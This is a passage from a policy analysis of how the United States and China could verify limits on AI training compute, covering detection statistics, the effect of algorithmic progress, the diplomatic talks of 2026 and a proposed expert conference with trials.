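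States can also spy on each other without an agreement. Intelligence agencies might find an undeclared site through its power supply, its heat or intercepted messages. Inspectors could then know where to look, which is far more useful than another random visit. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence without revealing its methods, so other parties to a treaty would have to trust its claim.

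### Questions for experts and questions for governments

Much of this research can go ahead without a treaty, because the experts can calculate results for several possible rules. They can't choose between the rules. The division looks roughly like this:

| Experts can find out now | Governments have to decide |
|---|---|
| How often a monitor misses training or raises a false alarm | How large a risk of a missed run they will tolerate |
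| How many chip-hours a run of a given size needs | Where to set the threshold |
| Which chips can take part in a large run, and how efficiently | Which chips the rule covers |
| How much of a secret run an exempt site could carry out | Whether to exempt military sites |
| What an instrument costs and how much it slows permitted work | Who pays, and how much delay is acceptable |
| What a rival could learn from the data that the instrument collects | Which secrets they are willing to put at risk |

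Military sites show why both kinds of answer are necessary. Suppose a country has two million chips and exempts 2 per cent of them for military use. The 40,000 exempt chips could pass 10^26 FLOP in 72 days, so an expert can warn negotiators that the exemption would allow several secret training runs of that size a year. Governments might still accept it, for instance because they will not let foreigners into their military computing centres, or they might look for another rule that does not depend on what happens there.

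The leakage of secrets needs more study. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct parts of AI models and even the text that users typed. A probe installed to detect training could therefore also help someone steal a model. Taking fewer readings might partially reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current ten million times a second, but their software worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256. The much slower meter at the entrance to a data centre would presumably reveal even less. Researchers could test this by asking a team to extract as much as possible from the recordings and reporting what it learned at each sampling speed.

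Harack and colleagues list further political choices, including how long inspectors must wait before checking a workload and whether a person or only a program may judge an unclear result. A six-month delay would protect recent work better, but a cheat could finish and use a model before anyone noticed. Experts can quantify the delay by estimating how long a training run takes, but they cannot say how dangerous six months' use of an undeclared model would be to a particular rival, or whether that rival should accept the risk.

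### When algorithms improve

Governments care about what an AI model can do, but the reference rule relies on training compute, which is only a rough guide to that. Better instruments will not fix this weakness. As developers find more efficient algorithms, they can build an equally capable model with fewer operations. All three studies warn that technical rules of this kind may stop matching the danger they are meant to limit.

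Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year:

| Years after the agreement | Compute for the same ability | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 29 days |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 14 days |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 days |
| 5 | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 22 hours |

After three years, a developer could use an eighth of the threshold compute to train a model as capable as those the rule was written for. The developer would not have to declare the training run, and even inspectors with perfect instruments would find no violation.

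Governments could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but this would make verification harder. With a million declared chips, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a secret run at an eighth of the original threshold, compared with about 380 for a run at the full threshold. Smaller hidden sites would also begin to matter, and more universities and companies would have to declare their work. Lower thresholds caused a similar problem in the test-ban talks.

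A threshold that counts only the original training run would also miss later training of the model and the way people use it. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the future danger to come from such training or use. Governments could include later training in the total, but inspectors would then need to follow a model through its history, perhaps across several owners.

Experts can prepare for a falling compute threshold by working out the cost and reliability of verification at several thresholds instead of one. They could also track how quickly the compute needed for a fixed set of tasks is falling, and publish the range of uncertainty. Negotiators would then know how soon a proposed threshold was likely to need revision, and whether inspectors could still verify compliance after it came down.

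## Whether AI verification research should wait for governments

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments were holding official talks on the risks of AI, but neither had committed to a limit on training compute. Verification researchers disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some want to build as much of a verification system as they can before governments agree on anything. Others think determined governments could verify an agreement with inspectors and fairly simple tools.

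### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In July of that year, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for tools to pace AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

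At a summit in Beijing in May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Their governments had held no official AI talks since May 2024, according to a commentary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's Commerce Ministry, reports that the first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States. At their Washington summit later that month, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

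Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. Officials had set the next dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

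| Date in 2026 | Step | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing summit | Starting an official dialogue |
| July | Open letter | Nothing |
| September | Amodei's essay | Outside evaluators at Anthropic, and a matching promise from OpenAI |
| September | Washington summit | A channel for AI incidents and another dialogue |
| November | Shenzhen summit | By Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions |
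| November | Trump's announcement | Unspecified "joint guardrails" |

None of these steps commits a government or company to a limit on training compute. Trump's announcement comes closest, because a decision to negotiate a limit in earnest would count as a political commitment. But he did not say whether the guardrails would include any limits.

### What the two sides want to discuss

Trump's public position changed during the autumn. In September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was leading China by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added. After the Shenzhen meeting he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety reasons, according to *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*, a Reuters report carried by 聯合新聞網.

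On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned that their interests would not always coincide (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

The Chinese state media article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, suggested an agenda that overlaps with Bessent's. Negotiators would first define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. The article also called for China to participate fully and for more countries to have a voice.

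China's government has similar concerns about who is included. When a reporter asked the foreign ministry on 16 November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). On the same day, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the restriction.

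The new restrictions would complicate any talks on compute. Inspectors would need a list of how many chips each country has and where they are, and American officials could use that list to enforce export controls. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the list was meant for arms control or for the trade dispute.

Experts in the United States and China expect modest results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel", with each country making progress separately, because binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now. The Tsinghua commentary likewise advises against tackling every part of AI governance at once, and suggests sorting shared risks into misuse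 by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced systems, and systemic risks (CISS).

The first AI rule that both governments accept may therefore have nothing to do with compute. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese news site Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. To verify such a rule, inspectors would need evidence that a company had tested a model properly and that the model in use was the one it had tested, which a power meter that detects training would not provide.

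### The case for starting early

Mauricio Baker, who later led one of the three studies that estimate what AI verification would require, drew lessons from nuclear arms control in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). He concluded that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level governments had managed before, but only with substantial preparation. Researchers would have to develop affordable, secure ways to check chips without exposing private information. Someone would also have to set up an initial, incomplete verification system, with enough legal authority and precedent for its gaps to be closed quickly once the political will appeared.

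Even an incomplete system, such as a register of new chips only, could make a later agreement easier to verify. Suppose a country has one million AI chips and the number doubles every year. If it registers every new chip but none of the old ones, after three years it will have eight million chips, seven million of them registered. The unregistered million could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days, so the register could not enforce a limit of that size. But if governments then agreed on such a limit, inspectors would have to trace one million chips instead of eight million.

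Engineers can design the register in Baker's second step without permission, but only a government can make chip owners use it. His plan therefore depends on governments accepting some monitoring before they accept a limit. An incident channel might lead them to accept monitoring, although the one announced in September gives nobody access to a data centre.

Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the time it takes to build and install equipment, including their proposed neutral data centre. Suppose design and testing took three of the five years they estimate, and production and installation took the other two. If governments agreed on a limit in 2029 and engineers started then, the system would be ready in 2034, or in 2031 if design and testing were already finished.

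The delay would matter more for AI than it did for nuclear tests. As algorithms improve, a system ready in 2034 would have to detect much smaller training runs than one ready in 2031.

Verification may also be a relatively safe subject for rivals to study together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares areas of safety research by the risks of working on them with a competitor, and finds verification mechanisms and shared protocols particularly suitable. Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security, adds that cryptographic methods might let the United States and China verify a treaty without revealing their secrets. If these methods work, early research could make governments more willing to agree and quicker to act afterwards.

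The people who build verification tools see a limit to what they can do alone. Amodo explains in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that some tools help verify several kinds of rule, while others are tied to a single claim, such as that training follows agreed code and data, or that a model in use has passed certain tests. Amodo wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most. Governments could do that without accepting any rule, much as in 1976 they asked seismologists to design a network without themselves promising to stop nuclear tests.

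### Inspectors in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart put less weight on unfinished technology because they expect governments with strong political will to rely on inspectors while engineers develop better instruments. The INF Treaty partly supports this view, since inspectors at Votkinsk relied on simpler checks until CargoScan was ready.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both of them work, published a draft agreement to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans before it is safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would use FLOP thresholds to limit the scale of training. It would also track AI chips, verify how they are used, and ban some kinds of research. The drafters acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

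The draft is useful to researchers even if no government adopts it, because it defines violations that they can try to detect. It also shows how much governments would have to accept under this approach. A government might let foreign inspectors into its data centres within months if it feared a catastrophe, but it probably would not if it only wanted warning of a rival's progress, because the inspectors might learn more about its work than it learned in return.

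Better technology reduces the political will an agreement needs, because a government with milder concerns might accept a sealed device but refuse to let inspectors read its code. Early research is therefore compatible with Scher and Thiergart's approach. Inspectors could do the checks that the technology cannot yet do, and research would help most if governments turn out to be only moderately interested.

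Under either approach, experts could spend years developing excellent methods to verify a compute limit that governments no longer want. Scher and Thiergart chose thresholds on training compute mainly because they help show the range of verification methods. They say that ideal coordination might restrict dangerous AI work directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They did not use that rule because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss such a rule in detail.

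### What research cannot supply

In August 2026, War on the Rocks published a sceptical analysis of a rule much like the reference rule of 10^26 FLOP. The United States and China would each declare every training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. The rule would only give each country warning of what the other was doing, without requiring either to stop developing AI.

Even this modest bargain requires a shared interest, which verification cannot create. Suppose warning of a rival's large training runs is worth 10 units to the leading country. In return, it must declare its own runs, which ends any chance of turning its lead into a permanent advantage worth 100 units. If it puts that chance at 5 per cent, its expected loss is 5 units, so it joins. At 20 per cent the expected loss rises to 20 units, so it stays out, and a more accurate monitor would not change that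 decision.

Trump's remark in September about not opening up while leading fits this reasoning. However, Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead also gives him more freedom to approve talks. A lead may make a government willing to discuss AI safety but unwilling to show anyone its data centres. If so, the dialogue is weak evidence that the United States would accept monitoring.

Attitudes can change, though. Trump rejected brakes on AI in September but announced guardrails in November, and a country that loses its lead may see the value of warning differently. Governments lack a shared interest today, which makes an early treaty unlikely, but that is a poor reason to stop research that takes five years.

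War on the Rocks also gives examples of secrets that monitoring could expose. A series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. Even a narrow report might reveal a company's schedule when combined with satellite images, hiring data and publications. Domestic opponents could also cite any remaining uncertainty to demand more monitoring, which would expose more secrets.

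The article's answer is what it calls filterability, the requirement that a monitoring system separate evidence about compliance from other information and let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The article calls it "conjecture" whether anyone can build such a system against a hostile state. Governments that worry about espionage therefore have at least as much reason to want research on it as governments that worry about cheating.

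### The joint paper of 24 November 2026

The Safe AI Forum, an American group, published a joint study by twelve researchers five days after the Shenzhen summit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on lessons from past cooperation to examine what the United States and China could verify together, and where the limits are. In March, the Forum's researchers had met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how the two countries regulate advanced AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Diplomats call such meetings Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from different countries, often with their governments' knowledge.

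Shih and colleagues ask how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete claims that inspectors can check. Xi and Bessent have both said, in some form, that AI must remain under human control. Inspectors cannot check this until negotiators say which systems it covers and what a human has to approve. A claim such as "No data centre on this list trained a model above 10^26 FLOP this year" is specific enough for experts to estimate how often they would catch someone who made it falsely. The official talks have so far produced only goals, so turning them into checkable claims would be useful whichever rule governments choose.

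The paper then discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They apply to safety commitments of many kinds, but the rule on declaring large training runs gives a simple illustration:

| Approach | Possible use for the reference rule | What the other country would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | A regulator or inspector examines the operator's records | The people who examine them |
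| Proof-based | The operator supplies cryptographic evidence of what its chips ran | The mathematics, and the computers that produced the evidence |
| Infrastructure-based | Devices in the data centre measure power or network traffic | The devices, and whoever made and installed them |

One advantage of oversight is that some of the institutions already exist. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the organisation's scientific advisers, says that the European Union, the United States and China all have laws or initiatives under which public bodies audit AI developers. It also warns that developers' own reports do not replace external oversight. A treaty would raise a further problem, because the United States would have to trust a Chinese regulator's audit of a Chinese company, and China would have to trust American audits in the same way. Governments could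 start with domestic audits and later ask for the cryptographic or physical evidence behind them.

Combining several verification methods makes cheating harder if their weaknesses differ. If each of three independent methods misses 40 per cent of violations, all three together miss 6.4 per cent. In practice the methods would share some weaknesses. For example, a secret, unregistered data centre would escape the auditors, supply no cryptographic evidence and contain no meters.

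Shih and colleagues discuss what would make joint research on verification trustworthy to both countries. They say the methods vary in maturity, and they want more research and testing, as well as contact with public authorities and companies, to find arrangements both countries would accept. They see this work as preparation for more capable AI systems that may require more ambitious measures. They therefore favour starting before governments have agreed, but with governments informed and involved.

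The paper is a less clear guide to official opinion, because twelve people who chose to write together are likely to be unusually optimistic about cooperation, and neither government has endorsed their conclusions. The private seismic stations of 1986 had influence partly because Soviet leaders already wanted what the scientists offered, and a joint paper could have influence for the same reason. In the meantime, it is useful because Chinese and American researchers have described the options in terms both groups accept. The experts of 1958 had to do this while their governments were waiting for an answer.

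### A possible expert conference on compute

The two governments could next send experts to a conference on verifying limits on compute. The official dialogue might host it, since Bessent already wants to exchange testing methods there. But trade negotiators run the dialogue under Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, so a finding about chips could become a bargaining point over tariffs. A separate group that reports to the dialogue would have some protection from this.

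Governments would have to give the experts a narrow question, such as "For undeclared training runs of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, how likely is each of several inspection systems to detect the run within a year, how many false alarms would the system raise, what would it cost and what secrets would it reveal?" Both governments should approve the three sizes beforehand. The Western scientists of 1958 went to Geneva without an agreed detection threshold and ended up choosing one themselves.

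The experts could answer part of the question with a table like the one below. It assumes that a country has a million declared chips, that an operator enters false records for the hours of a secret run, and that checking a false record exposes it half of the time:

| Random checks a year | Chance of detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 15% | 80% |
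| 400 | 15% | 80% | Over 99% |
| 4,000 | 80% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A similar table for undeclared chips would be much less certain. The experts should keep the two tables separate so that good results at declared sites don't hide poor ones elsewhere.

The conference would need chip designers, cryptographers, people who run data centres and people who have trained large models. The Bethe panel of 1958 spent much of its effort on earthquakes but had no seismologist. Experts from other countries that host many chips should also take part, because a limit would need those countries' help and China has asked for wider participation. Companies would have to supply some of the engineers, but they should not choose the tests because they have a commercial interest in low costs and light inspection.

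Each working group should include members from several countries, so that its conclusions are less likely to split along national lines than those of 1959. Governments could also state publicly that attending commits them to nothing, as with the seismologists' group, so that military officials have less reason to restrict what the experts explore.

The experts would first have to agree on terms in English and Chinese before comparing results, to avoid a confusion like the one over the seismograph in 1959. American and Chinese officials do not use the same name for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump prefers "super intelligence" and that China's foreign ministry has said it respects this wording, without adopting it. "Incident" is also undefined, and could mean a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or something else.

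### Producing the test data

Unlike the seismologists of 1958, experts on compute could generate their own test data. They could set up 1,000 chips in a country that both sides accept, which would cost about $40 million at $40,000 a chip. One team would do permitted work and sometimes hide training in it, while another team watched the monitors without knowing when training was hidden. A third group would keep sealed records of what the first team ran.

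The choice of chips would be partly political. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can get under approved American export licences, according to TechRadar, so both countries could own and examine it. China is also building its own chips, and the cluster should include some of them alongside H200s, because a monitor trained on American chips might not recognise AI training on Chinese ones. The new American rules on remote access might prevent Chinese experts from using some of the equipment over the internet, so lawyers would need to check them early.

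Statisticians could tell the experts how many trials to run. If the monitors catch the hidden training in 59 trials out of 59, the experts can be 95 per cent confident that they would catch at least 95 per cent of similar attempts, since a monitor with a 95 per cent detection rate would succeed 59 times in a row less than one time in twenty. To show a rate of 99 per cent, they would need 299 successes in a row. At one trial a day, the first test would take about two months and the second about ten.

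False alarms need a separate trial. If 1,000 chips do permitted work for 26 hours without an alarm, the experts can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one alarm per chip per year. A data centre with 100,000 chips could still have up to 274 false alarms a day at that rate. To show a rate a hundred times lower, the experts would have to run the same cluster for 110 days. They would also have to repeat some trials with 100 chips, and with 10,000 if they could borrow that many, to see whether the results depend on the size of the cluster.

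These figures apply only to cheating methods that someone has tried. The hiding team should therefore be free to invent disguises, earn a reward for each one that works, and know how the monitors work. Otherwise the trial would test the monitors against cheats who know less than a government would. Another team would try to extract secrets from everything the monitors recorded. The operators could use public models and invented data, so no real secrets would leak if that team succeeded.

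### Revising the findings

New evidence would change some of the numbers, so the experts should agree at the start on how to handle it, to avoid another dispute like that of January 1959. They could require a team from both countries to repeat any important new result within, say, 60 days. Until then, the old figure would stand, marked as disputed.

Publishing ranges would also prevent major disputes over small corrections. For the system in the table with 400 checks a year, if the trials show that a check exposes between 40 and 60 per cent of false records, the chance of detecting a run of 10^26 FLOP is between 72 and 85 per cent. A later estimate that a check exposes 55 per cent of false records would fall within the published range, so the range would not need to change.

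Suppose someone then invents a better disguise, and checks expose only 20 per cent of false records. The chance of detection falls to 47 per cent, and inspectors would need 1,000 checks a year instead of 400 to bring it back to 80 per cent. Negotiators could prepare for this by agreeing on a permitted range for the number of checks, with a maximum to protect the host country from unlimited inspection. The Soviet Union wanted a fixed quota in 1959 for much the same reason. If restoring the 80 per cent chance required more checks than the range allowed, governments would have to decide whether to raise the maximum, accept the lower chance of detection or change the limit.

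The conference should describe several verification systems and their weaknesses and let governments choose among them, as Fisk first proposed in 1958. It should not call any system "effective" or "adequate". Governments would also have to decide whether to exempt military computers, who can order an inspection, and what to do about a country that refuses one.

A fixed end date, perhaps 18 months after the first meeting, would make it harder for either government to cite unfinished research as a reason to postpone negotiations. The experts would publish their results on that date whatever their governments had decided. A smaller group could then repeat the main trials every year as chips and training methods changed.
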